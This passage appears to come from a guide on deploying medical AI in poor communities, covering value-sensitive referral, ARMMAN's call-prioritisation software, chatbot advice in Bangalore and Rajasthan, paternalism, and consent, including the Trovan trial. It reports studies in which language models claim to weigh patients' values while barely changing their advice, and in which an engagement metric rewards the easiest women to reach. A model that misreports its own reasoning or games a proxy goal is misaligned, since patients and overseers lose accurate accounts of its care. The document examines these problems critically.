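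### Telling a model what the patient wants

The obvious remedy is to tell the model about local values in its instructions. Basu (2026), in *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, tested something close to this with four models and two American cases, one of cancer and one of chest discomfort. Each case ended either with one of 12 statements from the patient, such as a preference for the safest option, or with no stated preference. The models rated how aggressive their own recommendations were, from 1 to 5.

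Every usable response to a stated preference reported taking the patient's values into account, but the ratings moved by an average of only 0.5 to 1.1 points out of a possible 4 (13% to 27%). The paper also gives this shift as 3% to 7%, which doesn't fit its own figures. For the eight statements that should have made treatment more or less aggressive, the rating moved in the expected direction in 63% to 100% of cases, depending on the model.

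Basu then tried six ways to improve one model, GPT-5.2. Asking it to list the patient's values first made its ratings move slightly less. Making it score each treatment against those values helped a little, but none of the improvements was statistically significant.

These results are weak evidence about how well models respond to patients, because the study used only two cases and a model's rating of its own advice may not match a doctor's. It is unclear how far the advice should have moved, since good medicine may leave little room for preference when a patient has chest discomfort. But the study gives a good reason not to accept a model's statement that it has considered somebody's values. To check such a statement, a team can run the same 100 local cases with and without a description of what the village wants, and count how many referrals change.

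*Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (Zhao, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 208 rare-disease cases, each with a choice between two defensible actions. All the models favoured justice, choosing it in 57% to 70% of the cases where it was an option. They mostly favoured equal shares over giving more to those in greatest need.

The models' choices were strongly linked to who the case named as the decision-maker. In the GPT models, the odds of choosing the option that favoured autonomy were 5.7 times as high when an individual was deciding as when a committee was, and 3.7 times as high when a medical team was. For the option that favoured beneficence, the odds were 4.2 times as high for an individual and 3.5 times as high for a medical team, again compared with a committee.

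Zhao and colleagues call this an authority bias, but they did not take one case and change only who decides, so their study cannot establish that the decision-maker caused the difference. Committees appeared mainly in cases about sharing scarce resources, where autonomy often had to compete with justice, the principle the models favoured most. Of the GPT models' responses to cases with a justice option, 324 involved committees and only 33 involved anyone else. A team can test the effect of the decision-maker directly by giving a model the same case of a feverish child three times, naming the mother, the grandmother or the district health committee as the one who decides. If the referral changes, the choice of decision-maker named in the instructions is affecting which children get referred.

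It may be safer to have the language model collect symptoms and explain the advice, while a separate rule with a written threshold determines who is referred. The village can then see the threshold and ask the team to change it. The model could still bias referrals through the questions it asks or the risk it estimates, so the team would have to check those against what happens to real children.

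### Three ways to handle disagreement

One threshold for a village also hides disagreement within it. In the earlier example, women counted a missed case as heavily as 30 needless trips and men counted it as heavily as 10. Those ratios give thresholds of 3.2% and 9.1%, so only the women would send the child at 7% risk to hospital.

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways an AI system can deal with such differences. One is to present the range of reasonable answers, which the paper calls Overton pluralism, after the political term for the range of acceptable opinion. In a clinic, the screen might show the nurse that about 7 in 100 children like this one are seriously ill. It might also show that some families here would go tonight while others would watch the child and come back if she stopped drinking, and the mother could then choose.

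This approach suits decision support, but autonomous software can't just list views, because it has to decide whether the child goes or stays. Somebody also has to decide which answers are reasonable, since offering "wait and see" for a convulsing child would make a dangerous choice look acceptable.

Steerable pluralism means that the system can adopt a particular view on request, such as the village's threshold or the family's own. Steering by group can lead to arbitrary decisions. If the software applied the women's threshold to mothers and the men's to fathers, it would send the same child to hospital if her mother brought her and home if her father brought her. Sorensen and colleagues warn that broad categories can reduce people to stereotypes. Asking each family avoids this, but then the software needs to know who answers for the family. Chandak and colleagues cite research indicating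 that current language models may also be hard to steer.

Under distributional pluralism, the system gives each answer as often as the population would. If 60% of villagers would refer a child at 7% risk, the system would refer 60% of such children, in effect by lottery. Two children with the same illness and wishes could get different care, and no one could explain why to their parents. Sorensen and colleagues recommend this approach mainly for simulating populations and piloting surveys, and note that randomness is undesirable where a system's behaviour needs tight control.

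For autonomous referral, steering is the most workable of the three approaches. The software could start from the community's threshold, always refer children with agreed danger signs, and let a family ask for more or less caution. A health worker, if present, can also explain the range of views. The technique can be simple. On the health questions in *VITAL* (2025), which tested all three approaches, plain written instructions generally worked better than ModPlural, a more elaborate method for representing different values.

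### ARMMAN: choosing what to count

A threshold settles one decision at a time, but when a system pursues a goal over months, the team has to choose what to count. The Indian charity ARMMAN phones pregnant women and new mothers every week with a recorded health message of one or two minutes. *Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 90% of the women live below the World Bank's international poverty line and that roughly 22% drop out within three months. Health workers can phone women to encourage them to keep listening, but they have time to call only a small share of them.

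From April 2022, ARMMAN used AI software called SAHELI to decide whom they should phone. It had served more than 350,000 mothers by the time the project ended in summer 2025. The software uses a method called a restless multi-armed bandit, after a gambler who can pull only a few of many slot machines' levers while all the machines keep changing. In outline, it works as follows:

1. Each week, the software classes a woman as engaged if she listened to at least one message for more than 30 seconds.
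2. It uses the records of similar women to estimate how likely she is to be engaged the next week, both with a call and without one.
3. It turns these estimates into a priority score, the Whittle index, which measures how much a call to her would add to listening over the coming weeks.
4. Health workers phone the women with the highest scores.

The scoring rule defines the software's goal. Each week, the software earns one point for each engaged woman, regardless of who she is or what she does with the advice.

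*Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Mate, Madaan and colleagues, 2021) tested an early version with 23,003 women over seven weeks. The study randomly divided the women into three groups of about 7,668. Health workers phoned an average of 225 women a week in each of two groups, choosing them by AI in one and by date of enrolment in the other. The third group got no extra calls.

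Without extra calls, the women's listening fell by a total of 1,944 woman-weeks from its starting level. The AI's choices prevented the loss of 622 of those woman-weeks (32%), while calling in order of enrolment prevented the loss of 101 (5%). The AI's advantage over no calls was statistically significant. Its advantage over enrolment order was large but not significant at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.098).

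The AI did well partly because it was selective about whom to call. In the first week, all of its calls went to women who had stopped listening, compared with 64% in the other group, and it favoured types of women who were likely to start listening again after a call. Its goal rewarded this, so a woman in greater danger who was unlikely to respond would have scored low.

*IRL for Restless Multi-Armed Bandits with Applications in Maternal and Child Health* (Jain, Varakantham and colleagues, 2024) reports that ARMMAN's staff told the researchers the software gave similar priority to mothers at very different risk of complications. The charity scores a woman's risk by counting how many of these apply to her: little schooling, a low income and no phone of her own. It thinks women with low scores can more easily find help elsewhere.

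Changing the points by hand was difficult. When Jain and colleagues removed the reward for keeping low-risk women engaged, 388 of the 597 high-risk women still had no chance of a call in simulations. They then tried inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from the choices people want to the points that would produce them. A call manager asks for calls to move from low-risk to high-risk women, the software learns new points, and the manager sees a forecast before approving them. With the new points, only seven high-risk women had no chance of a call.

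That test used the records of 2,127 women, and the method was not yet ready for use. The instructions also come from a manager. Mothers might agree that the neediest women should come first but measure need differently. The method could learn from their instructions just as well.

### From listening to health

Measuring how much women listen is useful only if listening leads to better outcomes. *Preliminary Study of the Impact of AI-Based Interventions* (2024) was an inconclusive first attempt to test this. *Beyond Listenership* (Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues, 2025) then reported a larger trial that enrolled 34,453 women in three waves. Interviewers who did not know each woman's group later asked about her health and her baby.

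In the first two waves, 30.6% of the women who had received a call were still taking calcium after giving birth, compared with 24.4% of similar women in the control group (p = 0.041). For iron, it was 28.3% compared with 23.4%, though this difference could more easily be chance (p = 0.098). The women who had received a call also scored higher on a question about their baby's birth weight, 83.6% compared with 76.6% (p = 0.008). Most of the other answers barely differed. In the third wave, where women already listened more, the researchers found no significant difference.

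Verma and colleagues present these results as confirmation that more listening leads to healthier behaviour. The evidence is weaker than that, for several reasons:

- The published results cover 22 questions. Chance alone would produce about one difference below 0.05, and the trial found two.
- The birth-weight question counted an answer as correct if the baby weighed 2.5 kg or more. A mother who accurately remembered a smaller baby scored nothing, so the question may have measured the babies' weight more than the mothers' knowledge. About 99% of both groups said they knew the weight.
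- The researchers surveyed only those women in the AI group who had answered the health worker's call. They could not apply the same filter to the control group, and women who answer such calls may also be more likely to take their tablets.

The control group received no extra calls, so the trial also can't show whether the AI's choices improved health more than calling women in order of enrolment would have. It's plausible that the calls helped some mothers keep taking calcium. Verma and colleagues rightly conclude that such projects need to consider more than listening, which is easy to measure every week.

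A team that sets a goal for referral software has the same problem, because any single number can improve while care stays the same or gets worse. The team therefore needs to track a second number alongside each one.

| What the team counts | How it can improve without better care | What to count beside it |
|---|---|---|
| Women who listen for 30 seconds | Health workers phone those who are easiest to win back | Calls to high-risk women; mothers who take their tablets |
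| Needless trips | The software refers only children who are obviously ill | Serious illness among children who stayed at home |
| Referred children who reach hospital | The software refers mainly children who live nearby | Referrals by distance from the hospital |

Serious illness among children who stayed at home is the hardest of these to count, because a clinic may never hear about a child who got worse. Somebody has to visit or phone a random sample of the families a week later. In the village without a road, this follow-up would show what happened to the children at 7% risk whom the software kept at home.

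## What to do when local preference and medical evidence conflict

Sensible people disagree about how much risk justifies a trip to hospital, so software can reasonably follow local wishes on that question. It is less clear what software should do when patients want a treatment that won't help them. *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (Raghunath, Thies and Jain, 2026) examined whether 200 adults in Bangalore, India, would accept advice that follows official clinical guidelines, whether or not patients expect it.

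### Antibiotics for a cold in Bangalore

Indian patients often receive treatment that guidelines advise against. In one study that Raghunath and colleagues cite, 61% of outpatients had an injection, though only 5% to 10% of cases required one. Raghunath and colleagues worked with two local physicians to write three cases in which guidelines and common practice differ.

| Patient | Guideline-aligned treatment | Common local treatment | Added explanation, in substance |
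|---|---|---|---|
| Man of 35 with a cold | Paracetamol if the fever rises, steam, rest and fluids | Antibiotics for five days, steam, rest and fluids | Antibiotics treat bacterial infections, not colds |
| Child of 18 months with watery diarrhoea | Rehydration solution and zinc | Rehydration solution and an antidiarrhoeal medicine | Antidiarrhoeals work quickly, but guidelines advise against them below the age of two |
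| Woman of 20 with tension headaches | Painkillers by mouth when the pain is severe, regular meals and sleep | A paracetamol injection, regular meals and sleep | An injection is possible, but guidelines recommend it only in acute cases |

The researchers turned the cases into WhatsApp conversations with three imaginary chatbots, all of which reached the same correct diagnosis. "Verity" gave only the guideline-aligned advice. "Max" recommended the common local treatment. "Clarity" gave Verity's advice and the explanation in the last column. Participants did not see the names.

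The first 100 participants compared Verity with Max, and 54% preferred Max, meaning they would accept its advice in at least two of the three cases. That majority was not statistically significant, so the paper's claim that most users reject guideline-aligned advice is too strong. The difference by education was much clearer, with 72% of people whose education had ended by grade 12 preferring Max, compared with 36% of graduates.

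Many participants thought a consultation should end with a medicine. One asked why anyone would miss work to see a doctor and go home without a tablet. Others relied on experience and called antibiotics a guarantee, an easy belief to form because colds get better anyway. Only two of the 100 chose Verity because antibiotics don't work on viruses. Some described Max as smarter or more empathetic, although the conversations were equivalent apart from the treatment.

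A different 100 people then compared Clarity with Max, and 85% preferred Clarity. Only 2% chose Max in all three cases, compared with 23% in the first group.

That is a large difference for one or two sentences of explanation, but the study can't show how much of it they caused. Nobody compared Clarity directly with Verity, and the paper does not report assigning people to the two groups at random. Clarity also used its explanation to argue against the treatment that Max was offering beside it. In real use, the rival advice might come from a pharmacist or a relative, who could respond.

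The participants all belonged to one large campus, about 70% were men, and their average age was 30. They read scripts about somebody else's illness. One person in the second group still thought the man with the cold needed medication because he had already missed work, and a patient losing wages would probably feel that need more strongly.

### Does the explanation inform or steer?

A team that adds a sentence because it changes people's choices may be practising paternalism, which means overriding or steering a person's choice for that person's own good. Gerald Dworkin's *Paternalism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines it more narrowly as interfering with someone's liberty or autonomy, without their consent, only because the person interfering thinks it will do them good. Withholding bad news from a patient is a standard medical example.

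Soft paternalism permits interference only to make sure that someone is acting knowingly and voluntarily. In an example from John Stuart Mill, a man is about to cross a damaged bridge, and nobody can warn him because nobody there speaks his language. A soft paternalist would hold him back until he understood the danger, then let him cross if he still wanted to. A hard paternalist would sometimes stop him even if he understood the danger and still wanted to cross.

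Paternalism can also interfere with either a person's means or their ends. Making a driver who wants to be safe wear a seat belt interferes only with the means. Forcing a helmet on a motorcyclist who cares more about feeling the wind than about safety overrides the end itself. Dworkin calls these weak and strong paternalism, but *Counting the Dragon's Teeth and Claws* uses "weak" and "strong" to mean soft and hard paternalism, so "means" and "ends" are clearer terms.

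The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that if a competent adult's choice is "voluntary enough", the criminal law should never interfere with it for that adult's own good. Arneson explains in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* that the standard for "voluntary enough" rises with the size and irreversibility of the possible harm. A choice is less voluntary if the person is mistaken about the facts, is coerced, or cannot think clearly. Arneson rejects Feinberg's absolute ban because sometimes a slight interference would prevent enormous harm.

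On either view, correcting a patient's factual mistake is acceptable. Most people who ask for antibiotics want to get better, so telling them that antibiotics don't work on colds helps them choose how to reach that goal. The Bangalore explanations did this openly and left the choice to the reader. One participant liked being able to cross-check the advice. Dworkin does not think even a warning label on a cigarette packet interferes with a smoker's liberty.

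There is also a good case against such explanations. Raghunath and colleagues call them "nudges", Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's term for ways of presenting a choice that predictably change behaviour without forbidding any option or greatly changing its cost. Critics object that some nudges work by exploiting poor reasoning. One participant valued the explanation because it showed that the chatbot was "educated". Someone who accepts advice for that reason has responded to the presence of an argument without weighing it, and might have accepted a bad one as readily.

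The same explanation can inform some readers and steer others. To find out which is more common, researchers could also test an equally long explanation with no relevant facts, such as a statement that the chatbot has considered the case carefully. If it persuaded as many people, the content of the explanation would hardly matter. A clinic can also ask patients to explain the advice in their own words. In the meantime, the explanation should include facts that count against the advice. Clarity's message about diarrhoea, for example, included the fact that the other medicine works quickly.

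### Why families in Los Molinos would not boil their water

An accurate explanation can also fail because it is unrelated to how people think about the matter. The anthropologist Edward Wellin published an example in 1955, which Everett Rogers retells in *Diffusion of Innovations*. In Los Molinos, a Peruvian village of 200 families, every test of the three local water sources showed contamination. A health worker called Nelida spent two years trying to persuade housewives to boil their drinking water, but she persuaded only eleven families.

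Villagers classed foods, drinks and medicines as "hot" or "cold", whatever their actual temperature. They considered raw water very cold, and sick people had to avoid extremes, so it made sense to boil water for them. Healthy people were not supposed to drink boiled water. Nelida, however, talked about germs. One woman asked how germs could survive in water that would drown a person, and whether they were fish.

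Rogers mainly blames the hot-cold beliefs, but his account includes other causes. Poorer women had little time to talk and saw Nelida as a snoop looking for dirt. She also concentrated on women the others would not copy, including one neighbours called sickly and another, from a highland family, whom they treated as an outsider. She ignored the influential villagers.

Nelida visited 21 families between 15 and 25 times each, and the eleven she persuaded were among them. Persistence worked with about half of those families and took roughly 30 to 50 visits for each family persuaded. Software could send reminders to all 200 families for almost nothing, but reminders would probably achieve less than visits from a person. The woman from the highland family, for example, boiled her water partly to win Nelida's approval.

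Lack of schooling doesn't explain such cases. Nichter's *Drink Boiled Water* describes a similar pattern in south-west Sri Lanka in the early 1980s, when most adults in the country could read and firewood was available in the area. A health inspector estimated that fewer than 10% of the rural families he regularly visited drank boiled water. People considered boiled water "light" and suitable for weak digestion, and believed fresh well water had strength.

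Nichter suggested building on a local belief by telling parents that light, boiled water suits the digestion of children under three. He did not test the idea, and his own observations show how it could go wrong. Some families wanted lukewarm water for the sick, so they recontaminated boiled water by cooling it with unboiled water. A team that bases its advice on a local belief has to check that people still follow the part that protects them.

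The psychiatrist and anthropologist Arthur Kleinman proposed a short set of questions in the 1970s that can help clinicians learn such ideas. In substance, they include:

- What do you call this problem, and what do you think caused it?
- Why do you think it started when it did?
- What does the sickness do to you, and how serious is it?
- What do you fear most about it?
- What treatment do you think you should receive, and what do you hope it will do?

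Software could ask two or three of these questions before giving advice, and the team could ask local families all of them before writing any explanations. But each answer applies only to the person who gave it. A system that stored "people here believe in hot and cold" and applied it to everyone would stereotype its patients. Kleinman later criticised training that reduces culture to a list of traits.

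### Advice in a local voice

Language models can easily produce text that sounds local. *Lessons from Nigeria and Kenya on Digital Colonialism in AI Health Messaging* (Addie and McNealy, 2025) compared 80 messages about vaccination and maternal health from ministries and local organisations with 40 from ChatGPT and S.A.R.A.H., a World Health Organization chatbot. According to the team's account in Gavi's *Vaccines and motherhood*, the AI messages contained more cultural references than the official ones, but those references were often shallow and sometimes wrong. One post for young Kenyans who feared that vaccination would harm their fertility used the phrase "YOUNG, LIT, AND VAXXED!", which does not address that fear.

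The official messages were more accurate but left little room for community knowledge, and nearly all messages of both kinds treated people as passive recipients of expert advice. These findings are the researchers' own judgments of the texts, so they do not show which messages Nigerians and Kenyans would believe or act on.

A local voice that people like can be dangerous when its advice is wrong. Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2026), in *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, showed 61 community health workers in rural Rajasthan, India, screenshots of four chatbots that gave the same health information in different voices. One said that babies should have the BCG vaccine at birth because a fellow worker called Radhika had said so, while another cited health department guidelines.

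The workers first chose which chatbots they preferred. They then saw correct and incorrect advice and said whether they would follow it. Some questions were routine, and others concerned situations where official advice clashed with what a family wanted.

| Voice | Times preferred, out of 61 comparisons | Correct advice followed (routine / contested) | Wrong advice followed (routine / contested) |
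|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 22 | 82% / 86% | 56% / 53% |
| What most local workers do | 36 | 87% / 71% | 57% / 80% |
| A fellow worker's story | 53 | 75% / 94% | 90% / 100% |
| The health department | 11 | 90% / 89% | 9% / 7% |

The workers were least likely to catch errors when the advice was in the style they preferred. One said that the official style made her slow down and compare the advice with what she knew. Another doubted a false rule about a missed vaccine but accepted it because a colleague had supposedly given the same advice.

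Each percentage is based on only 11 to 21 answers. The workers had 15 years of experience on average, and a patient who doesn't know the guidelines might trust a wrong answer more if it came from the health department. The contested questions are also harder to interpret. In one, a mother wants to give birth in a health facility but her family resists. The researchers counted "keep counselling" as correct, in line with official training, and "stop" as wrong. But a worker may stop because she thinks pushing harder would get her shut out of the house, which isn't a factual error. The routine questions don't have this problem, and the difference between the two voices was almost as large on those.

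Wadhwa et al. suggest combining a colleague's story with the official guideline. That might keep the advice friendly while prompting people to check it, though nobody has tested this. The story would also have to be true. The researchers made up Radhika's advice and told the participants so afterwards. A clinic that invented a colleague to win trust would be lying to its staff.

### A procedure for handling conflicts

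A team can agree with clinicians and residents before launch on how the software should respond when a patient wants something different from what it recommends. Otherwise the response will depend on whatever habits the model picked up in training. One workable procedure has three steps:

1. Find out whether the dispute is about facts, constraints or values, and check whether the patient is right about the facts.
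2. Ask who would bear the harm. Adults may take risks with their own health that they may not take with a child's. For the toddler in the Bangalore study, the software should refuse the antidiarrhoeal even if the parents insist. Some treatments also harm strangers, as when unnecessary antibiotics spread drug resistance. Arneson points out that interfering to protect other people is not paternalism, so the objections to paternalism don't apply.
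3. Choose among the responses below, which can be combined.

| Response | When it fits | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Comply | The request is safe, or any harm is small and falls on the adult who makes it | The patient takes agreement as proof that the treatment works |
| Explain | The patient has a factual belief that is probably mistaken | The explanation addresses a belief the patient doesn't hold |
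| Offer a compromise | A worry or a constraint lies behind the request, and something else can meet it | The compromise leaves out the part of the treatment that works |
| Decline | The treatment is dangerous, or would harm a child or other people | The patient gets it elsewhere and doesn't come back |

Suppose a man with a cold asks autonomous software for antibiotics. If he thinks they kill cold viruses, an explanation may settle the matter. But his reasons may be practical constraints, such as fear of losing more pay or being unable to afford a second visit if the cold turns out to be pneumonia. The software can offer something for the symptoms, a note for his employer and a free call in three days, and tell him which signs mean he should come back at once. It should also take his doubts seriously, because a diagnosis made without examining him could be wrong.

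If a patient has no signs of a bacterial infection but still wants antibiotics, the software should decline to prescribe them. Drug resistance is a stronger reason to refuse than the patient's own good, because the antibiotics would probably do the patient little harm. Raghunath and colleagues, citing the World Health Organization, report that resistance directly causes more than a million deaths a year worldwide and contributes to about five million.

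One course of antibiotics adds almost nothing to antibiotic resistance, and a tired doctor may give in for that reason. That reasoning fails for software, which applies one policy to every patient. If it handles 100,000 colds a year and half of the patients ask for antibiotics, prescribing them on request means 50,000 useless courses. Refusing won't prevent all of these, since patients in India also reuse old prescriptions at pharmacies, so the software needs to explain its decision too.

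Suppose a woman on malaria tablets also drinks a herbal tea that her grandmother makes. Whether the tea is harmless is a factual question, and the software may not recognise the plant's local name. Some herbs may interfere with medicines, as St John's wort does by weakening several HIV drugs. Even a mild tea is unsuitable for a baby under six months, who should have only breast milk.

If a malaria patient is drinking a herbal tea while taking her tablets, and a pharmacist finds no problem with it, the software can accept the tea and focus on making sure she finishes the tablets. It should not tell her that the tea cures malaria. It also should not scold her, because she might then keep quiet about the next remedy, which could be dangerous. If nobody can identify the plant, the software could ask her to stop drinking the tea until she has finished the tablets, which usually takes only three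 days.

The hardest of these cases is a woman who has lost a lot of blood in childbirth and refuses a transfusion. She may be afraid that the blood carries HIV. Staff can tell her how the hospital screens its blood, and if it screens badly, her fear is reasonable. Her family may be unable to pay or find a donor, which an emergency fund might fix. Or she may be a Jehovah's Witness who accepts what the doctors say about her chances but believes that God forbids transfusion.

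Overriding her in that last case would be hard paternalism about ends. Death is irreversible, so on Feinberg's standard the staff need strong evidence that her choice is voluntary. A clinician should talk to her without her husband or church elders in the room and make sure she understands that she may die. If she still refuses, the staff should respect her decision and offer whatever treatment she will accept, such as drugs that reduce bleeding.

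Arneson's argument is strongest when the interference is slight. It is weaker for a forced transfusion, which would violate one of the patient's deepest commitments, even though her life is at stake. Her death would also harm others, because her children would suffer. But if that were enough to override her refusal, hardly any parent could refuse life-saving treatment.

A child who needs blood is in a different position. Dworkin mentions laws that require transfusions for minors even when their religious beliefs forbid them. In both cases the software should alert a clinician immediately and record the patient's reasons in her own words. It should not judge whether a refusal is voluntary or keep asking until she gives in.

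### Relativism and the charge of imposing outside values

Some critics will say that a system that adapts to local values has accepted cultural relativism, the view that right and wrong depend on the culture, so outsiders have no standing to criticise a local practice. They may ask why such a system should not also help a chief fine women for giving birth at home, or leave a girl untreated because her family saves its money for her brothers.

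Adapting to local circumstances doesn't require relativism. The villages with and without a road had different referral thresholds, but both thresholds came from the same rule for weighing a missed case against a needless trip. Facts about medicines also stay the same across cultures. Antibiotics, for example, don't work against a cold anywhere. Under the procedure, the AI also stops deferring to local wishes when following them would seriously harm someone who hasn't accepted that harm, such as the girl.

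That reply is open to objection because those limits are value judgments too. For example, the procedure gives weight to an individual's voluntary choice, which is part of what Ruiping Fan disputed when he defended the family as the proper decision-maker. A community could fairly ask who chose these limits and why it should accept them.

This leads to the opposite charge, that the software imposes outside values. Addie and McNealy argue that global health programmes too often treat African professionals as people who carry out projects rather than help create them, while others elsewhere set the agenda. Clinical guidelines also contain judgments about which benefits outweigh which drawbacks. People who have heard foreign experts dismiss their customs for years have reason to be wary of a chatbot that corrects them.

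Communities disagree internally, so deferring to "local values" often means siding with whoever is most powerful. Where a claim comes from doesn't determine whether it is true. Local physicians helped write the guideline-aligned advice in Bangalore, and Indian patients will be among those who die if antibiotics stop working. Keeping quiet about this to avoid giving offence would deny poorer patients information that richer ones already have.

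Relativism doesn't support the charge either. The philosopher Bernard Williams pointed out that someone who thinks "right" only means "right for a given society" cannot consistently claim that everyone ought to leave other societies alone.

This answer is stronger for facts than for values, where outsiders can claim no special expertise. They may still argue for their values if they do so fairly. Feinberg, in *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle*, contrasts citizens who try to change moral beliefs openly, by argument and example, with those who use force or fraud. By that standard, a chatbot may tell a family why it recommends giving birth in a health facility, but it may not invent a neighbour who agrees or withhold other care until the family gives in.

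Before asking for permission to install the software, the team should tell leaders and residents which requests it will always decline. A community that finds those limits unacceptable can then refuse the software.

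## Obtaining consent and deciding who is told what

A community that accepts the software knowing its limits has agreed only to let the project operate there. Each patient must still decide whether to accept care from the software, and whether its maker may reuse what she tells it. Projects often merge these three agreements into one form, or into one meeting with the chief. A woman who wants treatment but doesn't want a company to train its next model on her records must then either allow the training or give up the treatment.

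### Three separate agreements

| | Community permission | Consent to care | Consent to data use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the team asks | Leaders and residents | The patient, or a parent for a young child | The same person, in a separate question |
| When | Before the project starts | Before the software first acts on the case | When nobody is in danger, and never as a condition of care |
| Form | Meetings, with a record of what each side promised | A conversation in the patient's language, then a signature, a thumbprint or a witnessed spoken yes | A separate yes or no for each use, such as improving the software or sharing records |
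| What happens after a refusal | The project does not start, or it leaves | A health worker treats the patient without the software | Care continues unchanged and the company leaves her record out |

*A single dose of azithromycin versus placebo for malaria in infants* describes a trial of the antibiotic in Mali in which researchers sought consent separately from the village, the household and the child's caregiver. They recorded the household head's spoken consent with a digital signature, and the caregiver made the final decision on treatment. A project introducing medical AI could copy this arrangement, which respects customary authority without letting it overrule the caregiver. But a mother who is asked last can refuse only by going against what her village and household have already accepted, so she should be asked in private.

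Communities can also change their minds. In a study in Niger, one of 30 communities declined to continue after 24 months, and *Reduction of Coronavirus Burden With Mass Azithromycin Distribution* reports results from the other 29.

Older children should have a say too. In a Ugandan malaria vaccine study, the agreement of participants aged 8 to 17 took precedence over their parents' consent, according to *African-specific polymorphisms in Plasmodium falciparum serine repeat antigen 5*. That rule suits research because a child can usually skip it safely, but a nine-year-old's refusal of an injection for meningitis should not carry the same weight.

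Mahamadou, Ochasi and Altman (2024), in *Data Ethics in the Era of Healthcare Artificial Intelligence in Africa*, also separate consent to data use from consent in the clinic. They argue that companies need explicit consent from every individual whose identifiable data they use to train software. The law may not require this. They cite a 2022 finding that 35% of African countries had no data protection legislation, though some, including Malawi and Ethiopia, have since passed laws. Staff should also explain that if a patient withdraws consent, a company can delete the patient's record but can't easily remove what a finished model has already learned from it.

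### Spoken consent and a real alternative

Many patients cannot read a consent form. The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's ethical principles for research, allows consent that is not in writing if researchers formally document it and have somebody witness it, as quoted in *Economics and industry do not mean ethical conduct in clinical trials*. A clinic could use the same standard for care by autonomous software. A member of staff would explain the system in the patient's language, and a witness who doesn't work for the project would confirm what the patient said.

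A thumbprint on a consent form doesn't prove that the patient understood it, so staff can ask her to say in her own words what the software will do, whether she may refuse and what will happen if she does. If she thinks that refusing means going home untreated, she hasn't yet given valid consent, even if she has marked the form. An audio recording lets others check the conversation later, but it is also health data, so she should be able to choose a witness instead.

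Patients who refuse the software also need another way to get care. In a Nigerian study of solar-powered light treatment for newborns with jaundice, families who declined still received routine care (*Solar-powered phototherapy for severe neonatal hyperbilirubinemia in low-resource settings*). For clinic software, the equivalent is a nurse who sees the patient the same day. If patients who accept the software wait 20 minutes and those who refuse wait five hours, most people with a sick child will accept it whatever they think of it. The team can time both queues. Months without a refusal may mean only that nobody knows how to refuse, so the team can also send somebody to refuse and see how staff respond.

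Some places will get autonomous software because they have no nurse. Patients there who refuse it go without care, and no consent procedure can change that. The project can still offer them a call to a clinician elsewhere, or let them hear the software's advice without allowing it to act.

### The Trovan trial in Kano

The best-known dispute about consent in northern Nigeria began in 1996, during the country's worst meningitis epidemic on record. Bacterial meningitis can kill, and it can leave survivors deaf or brain-damaged. Pfizer, the American drug company in the dispute, says the epidemic affected more than 100,000 people and killed at least 12,000 in six months. In the city of Kano, the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) was treating patients with chloramphenicol, a cheap antibiotic that the WHO recommended for meningitis epidemics.

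Pfizer had a new antibiotic, trovafloxacin (trade name Trovan). According to Lee's *Informed consent* (2010), an oral version was attractive because children could swallow it, avoiding both the infections that needles can spread and the need for skilled staff to give injections. Analysts also expected the drug to earn a billion dollars. Within six weeks of hearing about the epidemic, Pfizer had drawn up a plan for a trial. Planning one in the United States would have taken about a year or longer.

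Pfizer's team arrived on 3 April and worked in two wards of Kano's Infectious Disease Hospital. It chose 200 children from those waiting for treatment. Half received Trovan and half received ceftriaxone, an established antibiotic. The ceftriaxone injections were very painful, so after the first ones the researchers cut the dose for children who were improving to a third of the recommended amount. Pfizer maintained that this was more than enough. Ceftriaxone's manufacturer, Hoffmann-La Roche, said the cut could have made the drug less effective and skewed the comparison. The plan also called for a second blood test after five days, but the team generally dropped it because of a staff shortage, according to an internal Pfizer document. The team left after about two weeks.

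Five of the children on Trovan and six of those on ceftriaxone died, and others were left blind, deaf or paralysed. Meningitis itself can cause all of these outcomes, so the figures do not show that Trovan harmed the children. They are also not good evidence for Pfizer's claim that Trovan worked at least as well as the best treatment at the hospital. With about 100 children in each group, a difference of one death means little, and the reduced doses of ceftriaxone may have made it look less effective than it was. American regulators approved Trovan in 1998 for adults only and later restricted it after reports of liver failure. The European Union banned it in 1999.

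The families' main complaint is that nobody told them that the treatment was experimental, that they could refuse it, or that MSF was offering an effective treatment free of charge at the same site. This complaint does not depend on whether the drug was harmful. Pfizer's own protocol required staff to offer families consent documents or read the documents to them, and the families say staff did neither, in English or in Hausa, the local language. Pfizer said "verbal consent was obtained", but Lee reports that the company could produce no evidence that its staff had explained these things to parents. A witnessed record of what staff told parents might have settled the dispute.

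The ethical approval is also in dispute. Pfizer says the Nigerian government approved the study, and the company had an approval letter from a hospital ethics committee, dated March 1996. In *Abdullahi v. Pfizer, Inc* (2009), decided by the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, the families claimed that officials wrote the letter well after the trial and backdated it, and that the hospital had no ethics committee in March 1996. The court was deciding only whether the case could go ahead, so it had to assume the families' account was true. A Nigerian government panel did investigate, and Jegede reports that its leaked findings called the study an "illegal trial of an unregistered drug".

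The families sued in New York in 2001, and a judge dismissed the case. In January 2009 the appeals court revived it, holding that they could sue over experiments on people who had not consented. CRIN, a children's rights organisation, notes in its summary that the court thought such conduct could foster distrust and strong anti-American feeling. Kano State, which had brought its own civil and criminal cases in 2007, settled with Pfizer on 30 July 2009 for up to $75 million:

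- up to $35 million for a fund to support people who could prove they had taken part
- $30 million for health projects that the state would choose
- $10 million for the state's legal costs.

Pfizer denied wrongdoing, and the settlement ended Kano's cases without a ruling on whether the parents had consented. The first payments came in 2011, fifteen years after the drug trial. The BBC's *Pfizer* reported that four families whose children had died received $175,000 each, after DNA tests to establish who was entitled to the money. *Pfizer settles with victims of Nigerian drug trial* (Lenzer, 2011) reported that families and a leading American ethicist strongly criticised the settlement.

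By then, distrust over the Pfizer trial had already helped cause a boycott of the polio vaccine, which also had other causes. When Datti Ahmed defended the boycott in April 2004, he cited the Pfizer case, in which he said "our people were used as guinea pigs" with the approval of the health ministry and UN agencies.

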